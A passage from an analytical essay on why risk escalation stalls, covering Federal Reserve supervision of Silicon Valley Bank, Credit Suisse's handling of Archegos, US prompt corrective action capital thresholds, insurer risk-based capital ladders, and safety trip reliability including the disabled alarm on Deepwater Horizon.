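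Supervisors could take stronger measures, either by downgrading the bank's rating or by taking enforcement action, starting with a memorandum of understanding in which the bank commits to specific repairs. In 2021 staff told the bank to expect such a memorandum on information technology, but dropped the plan because they felt policymakers would not pursue it. After the liquidity findings that November, they considered lowering the bank's rating but questioned whether that was reasonable so soon after rating it satisfactory in July. Staff at the Federal Reserve Board in Washington then gave the San Francisco team a six-month extension for the first ratings under the system for large banks.

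Supervisors first downgraded the bank in August 2022. By then it was repeatedly failing its own liquidity stress tests, which estimate whether it could survive heavy withdrawals. Supervisors accepted the bank's description of the shortfall as "operational". The review concluded that the shortfall broke a liquidity regulation and should have led to a finding that required immediate action. Supervisors also spent more than seven months preparing a second memorandum, on the board, risk management and liquidity, but the bank failed before they delivered it.

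It was often unclear who could decide. The San Francisco team had formal authority to change ratings but in practice sought agreement from Board staff, who also had to approve any enforcement action against a bank of this size. Staff told the reviewers that they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence than before. The Federal Reserve OIG (2023), the central bank's inspector general, added that supervision had not kept pace with the bank's growth and complexity.

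Each delay looks reasonable on its own, because another examination would always have added evidence. But the supervisors faced no immediate consequences for waiting. If no one decided, the finding stayed open and the bank carried on as before, so the process worked like the weaker kind of trigger, which requires only a review.

### Rules for when to escalate

In *Bank Supervision* (2024), GAO, the auditing arm of the US Congress, examined the written procedures. It reports that Federal Reserve examiners had clearly communicated the corrective actions needed in all 16 of the Silicon Valley Bank concerns it reviewed. The bank therefore knew what it had to fix, and the weakness was in the next step.

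Federal Reserve examiners had ten factors to consider before recommending enforcement. The first was the number of open findings and how much they mattered to the bank's safety, but the procedures did not specify how many findings were too many or which issues counted as material. The tenth was any other circumstance that warranted action. Such a list can justify almost any decision, including waiting. GAO concluded that the lack of measurable criteria could have contributed to the delay, and the Federal Reserve agreed to its recommendation to add some.

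Federal Reserve officials defended the loose wording, saying it let examiners fit their response to each bank and to unforeseen risks. Most of the examiners GAO interviewed thought the procedures were clear and easy to apply. They still escalated late, so clarity was evidently not enough, because examiners can understand a rule that never requires them to act.

The FDIC, which insures deposits and supervises some banks, has gone further. Since August 2023, its examiners have had to consider enforcement when a serious matter is still uncorrected at the end of an examination cycle. An examiner who decides against it must justify that in writing to a manager, although the guidance sets no deadline for doing so. FDIC officials told GAO that they intended to make escalation the expected outcome. The FDIC had told Signature Bank about weak liquidity planning in 2018, and those problems were still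 uncorrected when the bank failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank. The FDIC took enforcement action only on the day before the failure. Under the 2023 guidance, examiners would have had to consider enforcement against Signature as early as 2019, but GAO could not tell whether they would have chosen it.

Suppose that, at Silicon Valley Bank, any finding that required immediate attention had led to enforcement after twelve months unless a senior official signed a waiver. The liquidity findings would have reached that limit on 2 November 2022, four months before the run, but by then the bonds had already lost much of their value. A six-month limit would have expired on 2 May 2022, ten months before the run, and given the bank a much better chance to change course.

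This test benefits from hindsight. GAO examined how supervisors escalated concerns at two banks that failed, so its review cannot show how many sound banks also have old findings on file. If similar banks had about ten open findings each, a six-month limit might send many of them into enforcement, and supervisors would soon sign waivers routinely. The limit would need to apply to only a few findings, which raises the question of how many findings supervisors should issue.

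### Fewer findings or earlier force

In testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023), a witness argued that supervision had drifted towards "examination-as-management consulting". The witness said supervisors already had enough powers and rules, and needed to focus on the core financial risks that brought the bank down.

The list of findings gives this argument some support. Judging by their titles, 13 of the 31 findings concerned information technology, data or cybersecurity, and only seven concerned liquidity or interest rates. Nearly 40% required immediate attention, whereas only about 5% of alarms in a control room should have high priority. The two shares are not strictly comparable, because a bank finding takes far more work to produce than an alarm. But a board with a dozen problems marked as immediate still has to guess which one its supervisor cares about most.

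In October 2025 two US bank supervisors, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, proposed to limit matters requiring attention to breaches of banking law and to practices that could materially harm a bank's finances. In November the Federal Reserve published operating principles under which examiners should prioritize material financial risks over processes, procedures and documentation.

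The Federal Reserve (2023) had drawn a different lesson in the letter accompanying its review, which listed improving the "speed, force, and agility" of supervision as its first aim. *Act early or pay later*, a study of supervision in eight jurisdictions by Balan, Restoy and Zamil (2025), supports acting early. They argue that nearly all banking problems first appear as poor governance, weak risk management or a flawed business model, often while profits and capital still look healthy. Supervisors find it hardest to act at that stage, because they have to rely on judgement and the bank can point to its results. Among other remedies, the paper suggests procedures that make the response more severe each time a bank fails to correct a known weakness. It also suggests letting the worst component of a rating determine the overall rating, so that strong capital cannot hide poor management.

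Silicon Valley Bank's main capital ratio was 12% at the end of 2022, above the average for banks of its size, so the US law that forces supervisors to act as capital falls was not triggered. GAO has asked Congress to consider adding triggers based on other signs, such as interest-rate risk, concentrated assets and poor management. FDIC officials saw benefits in this, but warned that signs from the last crisis might not predict the next one.

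The two sides disagree less than it seems, because supervisors can decide how many findings to issue separately from how strongly to enforce each one. Alarm standards call for both few alarms and a required response to every one. The risk in cutting findings comes from the test used to decide which ones to keep. Under a material-harm test, an examiner in November 2021 would have had to show that a poor contingency funding plan could materially harm a fast-growing, profitable bank. The examiner would have been right, but the finding could easily have looked like a complaint about documentation.

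Interest-rate risk is an even better example. Examiners noticed weaknesses in this area in their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations, but raised them only as written advice or spoken remarks until they issued a formal finding in November 2022. A long list of other findings may have distracted everyone, but the most important warning was missing from the list for most of that time, and shortening the list would not have added it. A shorter list also doesn't make anyone act on the findings that remain. GAO continued to press for better escalation in a follow-up report in November 2024, which found that the Federal Reserve had no enforceable standard on governance and risk management, and that the FDIC had no central system for tracking its recommendations across banks.

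### Archegos and the committee at Credit Suisse

Unlike the bank supervisors, Credit Suisse had numerical limits and staff whose job was to enforce them, but it still lost about $5.5 billion when one client, Archegos Capital Management, defaulted in March 2021. Archegos managed the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager, and bet on shares through swaps, contracts under which the bank paid Archegos any gains on the shares and collected any losses. The bank held a deposit, known as margin, as protection.

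In 2019 Credit Suisse agreed to cut Archegos's margin on new swaps from an average of 20% to 7.5%. The margin was also static, which allowed Archegos's leverage to change over time, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority, Britain's bank regulator. Archegos would deposit $7.5 million on a swap worth $100 million, and if the shares doubled in value, the same deposit would cover only 3.75% of the position.

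Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which an outside law firm wrote for a committee of the bank's directors, follows two indicators. Potential exposure estimated the most the bank could lose if Archegos defaulted, excluding the worst 5% of cases. Scenario exposure estimated the loss after a market fall of a set severity.

| Date | Indicator | Exposure | Limit | Multiple of limit |
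|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Potential exposure | Over $200m | $20m | Over 10 |
| 16 July 2020 | Scenario: severe crash | Over $600m | $250m | 2.4 |
| 22 July 2020 | Scenario: severe crash | $828m | $250m | 3.3 |
| August 2020 | Potential exposure | Nearly $530m | $20m | About 26 |
| 1 September 2020 | Scenario: "Bad Week" | Nearly $500m | $250m | Nearly 2 |

From 22 July 2020 until the default eight months later, Archegos was over its scenario limit almost every week. Staff had some reason to doubt the figures for potential exposure, because the bank had changed the calculation in January 2020 and the new results looked unreliable for all clients. But scenario exposure was a separate measure, and it was also too high. At the end of August the trading business argued for replacing the severe crash scenario with the milder "Bad Week" scenario. The risk department agreed, but Archegos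 was still over the limit. Early in 2021 the bank raised the two limits to $50 million and $500 million.

Around September 2020, the credit analyst responsible for Archegos told a supervisor that the risk unit inside the trading business was short of experienced people and was run by a salesperson. The unit's new head had previously handled sales to Archegos. The supervisor agreed, and they took their concerns to the unit itself. The unit told them it was making progress, but it had good reason to find the warning less alarming than the analyst did.

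The credit team then took Archegos to a new committee. Credit Suisse had created it to examine clients who brought in little revenue for the risk they posed, after losing $214 million on another client in March 2020. The investment bank's chief risk officer and chief operating officer chaired the committee, so the warning had reached people with authority. At the first meeting, in late September 2020, the chairs heard about the large, concentrated positions and about measures the business and the risk department had already agreed to. They asked the credit team to report any changes and to return to the subject at a future meeting, but set no deadline for ending the breaches or changing the margin. The committee was supposed to meet monthly, but it did not discuss Archegos again for nearly six months.

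By the second discussion, on 8 March 2021, the bank's exposure to Archegos's positions had grown from about $9.5 billion to more than $20 billion. This time the committee named a person responsible and set dates. It wanted Archegos to move within a couple of weeks to dynamic margin, which rises with the size and risk of the positions. If there was no progress by the middle of the following week, the bank would ask for another $250 million in margin. The bank's existing dynamic rules for Archegos's other trades would have required about $3 billion immediately, and even the less strict proposal already sent to Archegos called for $1.3 billion.

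Archegos ignored the proposal. Between 11 and 19 March, the bank paid out $2.4 billion of margin that Archegos was entitled to withdraw under the old terms. On 12 March, the bank also renewed $13 billion of positions for two more years, apparently by mistake. Share prices began to fall on 22 March. The head of the investment bank and the group's chief risk officer both recalled first hearing of Archegos on the evening of the 24th. Archegos defaulted on the 26th.

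The bank could have demanded more margin at three days' notice at any time in this period. On 8 March it still had two weeks before prices began to fall, enough to make the demand and see whether Archegos paid. Staff held back largely because they feared losing the client. The credit analyst had a more serious worry, that other banks held the same positions and a general rise in margin might force Archegos to sell. A demand in March might have triggered the default. In September 2020, when the positions were less than half as large, the same demand would probably have led to a smaller loss, or to Archegos taking its business elsewhere.

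The investigators found that the committee's decisions were often vague and not followed up, and that its members mostly addressed only clients relevant to their own businesses. The two heads of the division that dealt with Archegos were not members, and nobody invited them to the September meeting. Delay was also built into the process, because the bank's risk committees saw data that was four to six weeks old. If a committee meets monthly, a breach that just misses one set of figures can take about ten weeks to reach it. After the default, Credit Suisse set strict time limits for ending any breach.

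## Bank supervision: actions required by law when capital falls

Credit Suisse set its own deadlines only after its loss, but Congress wrote deadlines for US banks into law in 1991, after a decade of costly failures. Under a procedure called prompt corrective action, supervisors sort banks into five categories by their capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer have to. Supervisors must impose harsher measures as a bank falls through the categories, and must normally close it if it reaches the lowest.

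### How forbearance raised the cost of failure

During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, US supervisors often left weak institutions open, hoping they would recover. Such forbearance can save a sound bank that has had one bad year. It becomes expensive when the bank is insolvent and the government insures its deposits, because the owners have no equity left to lose.

Suppose a savings bank owes its depositors $100 million and has assets worth $95 million. If the supervisor closes it today, the insurer pays $5 million and the owners get nothing. If it stays open, the owners can put its money into a property venture with a 30% chance of gaining $10 million and a 70% chance of losing $10 million. The venture loses $4 million on average, but the owners keep $5 million if it succeeds and are no worse off if it fails. The insurer's expected loss rises from $5 million to $10.5 million. The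 supervisor may still prefer to wait, much as the plant's directors did in June, because closing the bank makes its failure certain, while waiting leaves a 30% chance of avoiding it.

In April 1991 GAO published a review of 72 banks that had struggled to meet minimum capital standards. Supervisors had wide discretion and preferred to work informally with the banks' managers. Their efforts failed to raise capital or correct the underlying problem in about half of the cases, and GAO judged that they should have used stronger measures in 37 cases. Banks usually improved when supervisors used their strongest powers. This is only suggestive evidence that those powers work, because supervisors chose where to use them and may have picked banks that could still be saved.

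A month earlier, GAO had testified in favor of a "tripwire system" that would tie prompt and forceful action to specific unsafe practices. It wanted triggers besides capital because supervisors had reported that capital shortages usually resulted from bad assets, weak earnings or poor management. In December 1991 Congress passed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act, which required supervisors to act when a bank's capital fell. The act also required them to write standards for the earlier signs, but those standards never gained the same force.

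### The five categories

The ratios that applied to national banks in July 2026 are in eCFR's *Capital measures and capital categories*, part of the US government's online text of federal regulations.

| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Common equity | Leverage | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more | None |
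| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more | Needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% | Must file a plan to restore capital, and may not grow freely |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% | Supervisor must impose at least one measure from a list |
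| Critically undercapitalised | – | – | – | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | Closure within 90 days, unless supervisors document a better course |

The first three ratios divide capital by risk-weighted assets. Common equity is the strictest definition of capital, Tier 1 adds a few similar instruments, and total capital also counts some long-term debt that would absorb losses in a failure. The leverage ratio divides Tier 1 capital by all assets, whatever their risk. A bank has to meet every minimum, so falling short on one ratio is enough to put it in a lower capital category. The largest banks face an additional leverage test.

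Supervisors close a bank when its capital falls to 2% of its assets, before the owners' money has run out, so that selling the assets can still cover the bank's debts. That works only if the assets are worth at least 98% of what the books show. Supervisors chose the lowest closure level allowed by the statute, which is in the U.S. Code's *Banks and Banking* title. The highest level allowed is 65% of the minimum leverage ratio, or 2.6% with today's minimum of 4%.

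### One bank on the way down

A hypothetical national bank has $1 billion in assets, or $750 million after risk-weighting. All its capital is shareholders' equity, so every capital ratio has the same numerator. Its property loans start to go bad, and each loss reduces its equity, total assets and risk-weighted assets by the same amount.

| Report due | Equity | Share of risk-weighted assets | Share of total assets | Category |
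|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January | $90m | 12.0% | 9.0% | Well capitalised |
| 30 April | $70m | 9.6% | 7.1% | Adequately capitalised |
| 30 July | $55m | 7.7% | 5.7% | Undercapitalised |
| 30 October | $38m | 5.4% | 4.0% | Significantly undercapitalised |
| 30 January | $18m | 2.7% | 1.9% | Critically undercapitalised |

By April the bank has lost $20 million but faces almost no new restrictions. The first serious consequences follow the July report. The bank may not pay dividends. Until its supervisor, the OCC, accepts a plan for restoring its capital, it also needs special approval to grow, open branches or enter new lines of business. Any parent company must guarantee the plan, up to 5% of the bank's assets, or about $48 million.

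eCFR's *Prompt Corrective Action* gives the bank 45 days, until 13 September, to file the plan and the OCC another 60 days, until 12 November, to respond. By then, the October report has already put the bank in the next category down, and its equity is $38 million rather than the $55 million on which the plan was based.

When a bank is significantly undercapitalised, the OCC must choose at least one measure from a list. The law presumes that it will require the bank to sell shares or merge, to limit dealings with affiliated companies and to cap the interest it pays on deposits, unless the OCC finds that these measures would not help. The OCC can also shrink the bank or dismiss its directors. Senior executives need the OCC's written approval for any bonus or pay rise.

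The second January report starts the 90-day clock, which runs out on 30 April. By that date the OCC must appoint a receiver, who takes over the bank and winds it up, or, if the FDIC agrees, a conservator, who runs it. The OCC may take another course, but few overrides have such strict conditions. It must document why that course would better protect the insurance fund, and the FDIC, which pays if the bank fails, must agree. The decision lapses after 90 days, and the bank then closes unless the two agencies renew it.

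The exception narrows after 270 days, on 27 October. If the bank's equity still averages 2% of assets or less over the next calendar quarter, the OCC must appoint a receiver. It can avoid this only if the bank has positive net worth, is keeping to an approved plan, is profitable or has sustainably rising earnings, and is reducing its share of bad loans, and if the heads of both agencies certify that they do not expect it to fail. A critically undercapitalised bank can therefore stay open for about a year without meeting these conditions, but only if both agencies keep renewing their decision.

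The law does less to make supervisors themselves meet its deadlines. When a bank failure costs the deposit insurance fund more than $50 million, the agency's inspector general must investigate how the agency supervised the bank and publish the findings, usually within six months. This gives supervisors a reason to act, but the investigation happens only after the fund has lost the money.

### Why capital gives a late warning

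Peek and Rosengren (1996) asked in *The Use of Capital Ratios to Trigger Intervention in Problem Banks* whether the legal thresholds leave enough time to rescue a bank, since capital is a lagging indicator. They concluded that examiners would usually find the problem before a bank crossed the thresholds, because examiners use far more information than one ratio. Jones and King (1995) applied the new categories to banks from 1984 to 1989 and similarly found that most of the banks at serious risk of failure would not have counted as undercapitalised.

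The financial crisis was the law's first hard test. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) tracked the 569 banks that fell into one of the three lowest capital categories between January 2006 and September 2010.

| Outcome by September 2010 | Banks |
|---|---|
| Failed | 270 |
| Still undercapitalised or on the FDIC's list of problem banks | 223 |
| Merged or wound up at little or no cost to the insurance fund | 46 |
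| Open and off the problem list | 30 |

Only about one in twenty had clearly recovered. Another 25 banks failed without ever having been recorded as undercapitalised, some because they ran short of cash while their capital still looked adequate, as Silicon Valley Bank later did. Of the 270 that failed after crossing a threshold, 108 first crossed it at one of the two lowest levels, too late for the measures meant for the undercapitalised stage to work. Nearly half of the failed banks had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less, which leaves little time for a procedure in which the plan alone can take 105 days.

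Supervisors had known about problems at most of these banks for much longer. GAO checked 252 of the failed banks against their supervisors' watch lists and found that 82.5% had appeared on them in the two years before failing. The median time from listing to failure was 631 days. Of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half received no formal or informal enforcement action until the last 180 days before failure, and 28% received none until the last 90. For later failures, these shares fell to about 22% and 8%. The Federal Reserve rejected the description of its enforcement as inconsistent, but GAO found cases of late enforcement at every agency.

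These figures leave out the listed banks that survived. The FDIC's problem list, which is narrower than a watch list, held 860 banks in the third quarter of 2010, and 157 banks failed that year. A law that required drastic action against every listed bank would have applied to many that survived the crisis.

Longer records suggest measures that might give an earlier warning. *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) uses data on most US commercial banks from 1863 to 2024 and finds that asset losses rise and solvency weakens before failure. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) tests how well supervisors' ratings separate banks that fail from banks that survive. When one of each is compared, the failing bank has the worse rating about 96% of the time a year before failure, but only about 66% of the time four to five years before, where guessing would be right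 50% of the time. Four to five years ahead, past lending growth does better, at about 74%, although successful banks also grow fast.

### Whether the law reduced losses

Comparing bank failures before and after the law proves little about its effect, because the economy influenced the totals far more than any supervisory rule could have. Failures fell from 180 in 1992 to 4 in 2004, but the economy was growing for most of that time. More than 300 banks then failed in the crisis that began in 2007, costing the insurance fund almost $60 billion.

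Economists have tried to estimate what the law would have saved had it applied earlier. An FDIC history of the 1980s counted 340 banks that were critically undercapitalised and eventually failed. Supervisors let them stay open past the deadline the law later set, but the median overrun was only two quarters, and the FDIC estimated that closing them on time would have saved little compared with the total cost of failures. Gilbert, in *Comment on Examination and Enforcement*, thought even this small estimate was too high. Supervisors were already struggling to keep up with closures, and faster ones would have left less time to find buyers, whose bids usually make a failure cheaper.

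The FDIC's estimate may also have been too low, because it included the banks' running costs and the extra interest they paid during the overrun but not losses from new gambles like the property venture. Those losses were the main argument against forbearance. Peek, commenting at the same FDIC symposium, thought such gambles were mostly a problem at savings and loan institutions, and the 340 were commercial banks. The finding that late closure cost little therefore applies to the part of the industry where late closure was probably least harmful.

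GAO compared banks that failed in the same crisis. All 270 that went through prompt corrective action caused losses to the insurance fund, and the median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets. For the 25 that failed without going through it, the median was 29.1%. After GAO adjusted for differences in the banks' finances, those that had gone through the procedure cost the fund 1 to 3 percentage points less, a difference that could be due to chance. At the 27.7% median, the invented bank would cost the fund about $257 million, although its last report showed $18 million in equity. Most of that loss would already have existed before the law required anyone to close the bank.

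This comparison cannot settle whether the law was worthwhile. It covers only banks that failed, so it misses any that raised capital early to stay above the thresholds. The group has only 25 banks, which tended to be larger than the others and to fail for different reasons. The Federal Reserve also objected that troubled banks had nowhere to raise capital in those years, whatever supervisors did. GAO replied that a crisis is exactly when the law has to work. The evidence does show that closing banks when capital falls to 2% cannot be relied on to spare the insurance fund heavy losses.

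### What stricter supervision changes

The effect of supervision is hard to measure because supervisors are toughest on the weakest banks. Peek and Rosengren dealt with part of the problem by comparing the same New England banks just before and after a formal order, and found that lending and asset growth fell sharply. Peek drew cautious conclusions from this, because a troubled bank that has to shrink may sell its best loans first and end up riskier.

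*Supervising Failing Banks* has a better design. Many state-chartered banks alternate between state and federal examiners on a fixed schedule, and state examiners are more lenient. Whether a bank had a strict or lenient examiner when the financial crisis began therefore depended largely on whose turn it was. Correia and colleagues checked that the two groups of banks were similar in size, capital, bad loans and ratings at the end of 2007, then tracked their outcomes.

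| Outcome | Effect of strict supervision | Average in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure | 3.2 percentage points higher | 3.4% |
| Time to failure, among banks that failed | 432 days shorter | 962 days |
| Cost to the insurance fund, as a share of assets | 9.2 points lower | 22% |
| Growth in lending, mid-2008 to 2013 | 5.8 points lower | 14% |

The results on time and cost are based on 116 failures, and the cost result is only weakly significant. Costs may also have fallen partly because strict supervisors closed healthier banks, which are cheaper to wind up. With more failures at a lower cost each, the total cost could be higher or lower. Some of the lost lending was loans that should never have been renewed, but some was probably credit to sound businesses.

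Both groups of banks faced the same capital thresholds, but their outcomes differed greatly. This was possible because, as Correia and colleagues explain, supervisors close banks on the basis of reported equity, and examiners help determine that figure when they make a bank recognise its losses. Suppose that in July the invented bank persuades its examiner that its loans are worth $5 million more, about 0.5% of its assets. It then reports $60 million in equity and a ratio of 8.3%, which keeps it in the adequately capitalised category without anyone waiving the law. Congress tied the required action to a number, which moved much of the discretion into the valuation of loans, where it is harder for outsiders to see.

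### The case for a late deadline

Supervisors who spoke to GAO described the law as a backstop for cases where other measures had stalled, for example because a bank was contesting an order. They did not defend it as an early warning. State supervisors often face strong pressure to leave a local bank open, and a federal deadline gives them the authority to close it and a procedure to follow. The 90 days also give the FDIC and possible buyers time to inspect the bank's loans, which leads to higher bids. This partly answers Gilbert's worry, since a deadline known in advance leaves more time for an orderly sale than a sudden closure does.

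FDIC officials added that banks hold spare capital to stay above the thresholds. If so, most of the law's benefit may come at banks that never fall below one, and a study of failed banks would miss that benefit. Banks would hold some of this spare capital anyway, because lenders and large depositors also prefer a well-capitalised bank.

The critics are mostly concerned with an earlier stage. A 90-day limit can stop supervisors from keeping an insolvent bank open for years, but it has no effect during the two years when the bank is on a watch list and still has respectable capital. The law may even make a late rescue harder, because investors hesitate to put money into a bank whose closure could wipe out their investment within months. One industry group complained that the thresholds force banks to preserve capital in a downturn instead of using it. Several officials expected large banks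 to get more time or public money than small ones, and this happened in the crisis.

Of the 29 specialists GAO surveyed, 23 wanted to keep the law but change it. The most popular options were to adjust the thresholds for each bank's risks, to raise them, and to add a trigger based on something other than capital. Supervisors have since raised some thresholds. Rules published in 2013 added the common equity test and raised the Tier 1 ratio for an adequately capitalised bank from 4% to 6%, but left the closure level at 2%. In March 2026, however, supervisors proposed rules that would reduce the common equity requirement by 4.8% to 7.8%, depending on the size of the bank, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026). Where the reduction comes from lower risk weights, a bank with the same loans and equity would report a higher ratio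 and cross a threshold later.

### Why the earlier triggers did not become binding

Congress did try to make supervisors act before capital fell. A companion section of the 1991 Act required them to write standards for management, pay, asset quality and earnings, and the standards for asset quality and earnings had to be numerical. A bank that missed a standard might have to file a plan, and if it then failed to carry out the plan, supervisors had to issue a public order against it. In 1994, before these rules had much chance to work, Congress removed the requirement for numbers and let supervisors issue guidelines instead of regulations. GAO concluded in 1996 that supervisors had about as much discretion as before 1991, and found in 2007 that they had made little use of the section.

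During the 1990s supervisors tried to build the concentration of a bank's loans into its capital requirement. They left the matter to examiners instead, partly because they could not find a measure they trusted. A limit on property lending that suits a diversified city bank could ruin a small bank in a farming town, where there is only one kind of borrower. Capital has the advantage that a dollar of it absorbs a dollar of loss at any bank.

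False alarms were the other concern. GAO showed that indicators available at the time would have helped predict failures. An increase of one standard deviation in bad loans raised a bank's estimated chance of failing within a year from 2.8% to 7.8%. A model that combined several indicators estimated an average chance of failure of about 20% for banks that went on to fail without crossing a capital threshold, and about 3% for healthy ones. That difference is useful for deciding which banks to examine, but it is a weaker basis for dismissing a bank's directors, since four out of five banks with a 20% chance of failure will survive the year. The FDIC warned of unintended consequences and wanted more study. GAO was not convinced, and 26 of the 28 specialists who answered thought a trigger based on asset quality would make the law more effective.

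The required action matters here as much as the indicator that triggers it. The cost-loss rule would not justify closing a bank with a 20% chance of failure, but it could easily justify stopping its dividend or its growth until bad loans fell. GAO's 1991 proposal linked particular practices to particular responses, so it could have started with mild measures like these. Supervisors agreed in 2011 to consider more triggers, but GAO was still asking Congress for them in 2024, after Silicon Valley Bank failed.

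Supervisors can already act on grounds other than capital. They may treat a bank as one category lower when it is in an unsafe condition, or when it has not corrected a poor rating for asset quality, management, earnings or liquidity, but they cannot use this power to move a bank into the critical category. Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026) reports that on 27 August 2026 the two agencies finalised a narrower definition of an "unsafe or unsound practice", the usual ground for a formal order, which they had proposed the year before. Since 2 November, a practice has met the definition only if it departs from prudent standards and has caused, or is likely to cause, material financial harm. Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable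 standards through guidance. Because these grounds are now narrower, supervision relies more on the capital trigger, which comes late.

### The ladder for insurers

US insurance regulation has a similar set of escalating thresholds. The states base them on model laws from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. These laws use a formula to calculate a benchmark amount of capital, called the authorised control level, from an insurer's risks.

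| Capital as a share of the benchmark | What follows |
|---|---|
| Below 200% | The insurer must file a plan to correct the problem |
| Below 150% | The regulator must also examine the insurer and can order specific corrections |
| Below 100% | The regulator may take control |
| Below 70% | The regulator must take control |

As in banking, the regulator can delay the last step. It can wait up to 90 days if it reasonably expects the insurer to recover in that time. Unlike the banking ladder, the insurance ladder has a separate level at which the regulator may take control, some way above the level at which it must. This lets a regulator act early, but one inclined to forbearance can still wait until capital falls to the lower level.

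Insurers also face a binding trigger based on more than capital. A property and casualty insurer with capital of 200% to 300% of the benchmark must file a plan if its claims and expenses exceed 120% of its premiums. Such an insurer is losing money on its policies while its capital still appears adequate. GAO wanted bank supervisors to step in at roughly this stage. Because the rule requires only a plan, a false alarm means some paperwork and management time for the insurer.

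## Triggers that act automatically or by a fixed deadline

A pressure switch on a chemical tank leaves less room for argument than even the strictest deadline in banking law, which starts from a figure that examiners and bankers can dispute. Nuclear regulators, stock exchanges and aid agencies also use triggers that leave little to decide once they are met. Some act within seconds, and others set a deadline for a required action.

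### How a safety trip works

Engineers call an automatic trigger of this kind a safety instrumented function. On the tank, a sensor measures the pressure, a logic unit compares the reading with a fixed value called the trip point, and a valve shuts the feed or opens a vent. According to HSE's *Inspection of Loss of Containment (LOC)*, a guide for offshore inspectors, it is good practice for the function to work without any response from an operator. An alarm may sound at a lower pressure, giving the operator time to correct the problem before the trip stops production.

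The trip point can be closer to the dangerous pressure than a threshold that depends on an operator's rounds, because the sensor reads continuously. With hourly readings, the highest safe threshold for the tank was 8.8 bar. Continuous readings eliminate the 2 bar rise that could go unseen between rounds, so the trip point could be as high as 10.8 bar with the same gauge error and twenty minutes of venting. If the directors set it at 10 bar, the operator has an hour after an alarm at 8 bar to prevent the stoppage.

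The trip may go years without operating, and a valve that has stuck open looks like a working one until the pressure rises. Engineers therefore estimate the average probability of failure on demand (PFD), which is the chance that the function will not work when the plant needs it. Let λ be the rate of dangerous failures that stay hidden until a test, and T the time between tests. Just after a test, the probability of a hidden failure is close to zero. It rises to about λT just before the next test, so on average it is half of that:

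average PFD ≈ λT / 2

Suppose hidden failures occur at a rate of 2 per million hours and the plant tests the function once a year, or every 8,760 hours. Then λT is about 0.0175 and the average PFD is about 0.009, or one failure in roughly 114 emergencies. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, also interpret the average PFD as the share of time the function is out of action. In this example, the tank's trip would be out of action and undetected for about 77 hours a year on average.

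International standards sort these functions into four safety integrity levels. Level 1 covers an average PFD between 0.1 and 0.01, level 2 covers 0.01 to 0.001, and each further level is ten times stricter. The tank's trip is only just within level 2. If the plant tested it every 14 months instead of every 12, the trip would drop to level 1. Postponing a test saves the plant money immediately but makes the trigger more likely to fail when needed, even though its threshold stays the same.

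A good test record provides little reassurance, because at this failure rate a single function develops a hidden fault only about once in 57 years. A manager could spend a whole career at the plant without seeing a test fail.

The calculation also depends on what the test can find. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* uses a hypothetical valve with 0.016 dangerous failures a year, which the plant can test fully only during its shutdown every four years. Its average PFD is 0.032. If the crew also moves the valve part of the way every three months, the average falls to 0.015. Doing this every hour would reduce it only to 0.014, because some faults show up only in the full test. Some other parts can't be tested at all. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* gives the example of explosion-suppression canisters, which a test would destroy.

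Even so, a simple trip compares well with an operator. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* credits a basic alarm, which relies on an operator to act, with cutting the risk by a factor of ten at most. If the tank would otherwise reach a dangerous pressure once every five years, it would burst about once in 50 years with only the alarm and about once in 570 years with only the trip.

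### Who may switch a trip off

Crews sometimes need to bypass a trip, for example to start up the plant or repair a sensor. During the bypass, the trip offers no protection. The tank's trip can be bypassed for only about 11 hours a year before its average PFD passes 0.01. A week of bypass in a year would add 0.019, more than twice the contribution of all the trip's hidden faults. The crew can partly make up for a bypass by watching the tank more closely, but only if everyone on shift knows about it.

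HSE expects any bypass of safety-critical equipment to have a written risk assessment, a time limit and approval from someone more senior than an ordinary bypass requires, with further approval for any extension. It also expects someone to assess the combined effect when several bypasses are active at once. Operators are expected to pass on the list of bypasses at each shift change, and staff both offshore and onshore are expected to audit it. Inspectors are told to look into any emergency shutdown override that lasts longer than one shift, and any override key left in its panel.

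### The inhibited alarm on Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 people. Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, testified that the general alarm had been "inhibited". According to Reuters' *Key rig alarm disabled before blast* (2010), he said managers did not want false alarms to wake people at three in the morning. PBS's *Oil rig alarm system was disabled before explosion technician says* reports that the system had been inhibited for a year.

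According to the U.S. Coast Guard's investigation report (2011), readings from certain gas detectors still reached the control panel, but no alarm sounded. The general alarm, which warned the whole crew, was designed to be sounded by hand. Rig procedure called for someone to sound it once two gas detectors had activated, but nobody did so at that point.

Transocean, which owned the rig, defended the manual design. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Transocean criticizes USCG draft report on Deepwater Horizon*, the company argued that automatic general alarms produce repeated false alarms, which injure people and eventually teach the crew to ignore them. This is a reasonable argument for having a person check before waking everyone, but it does not justify silencing detectors indefinitely.

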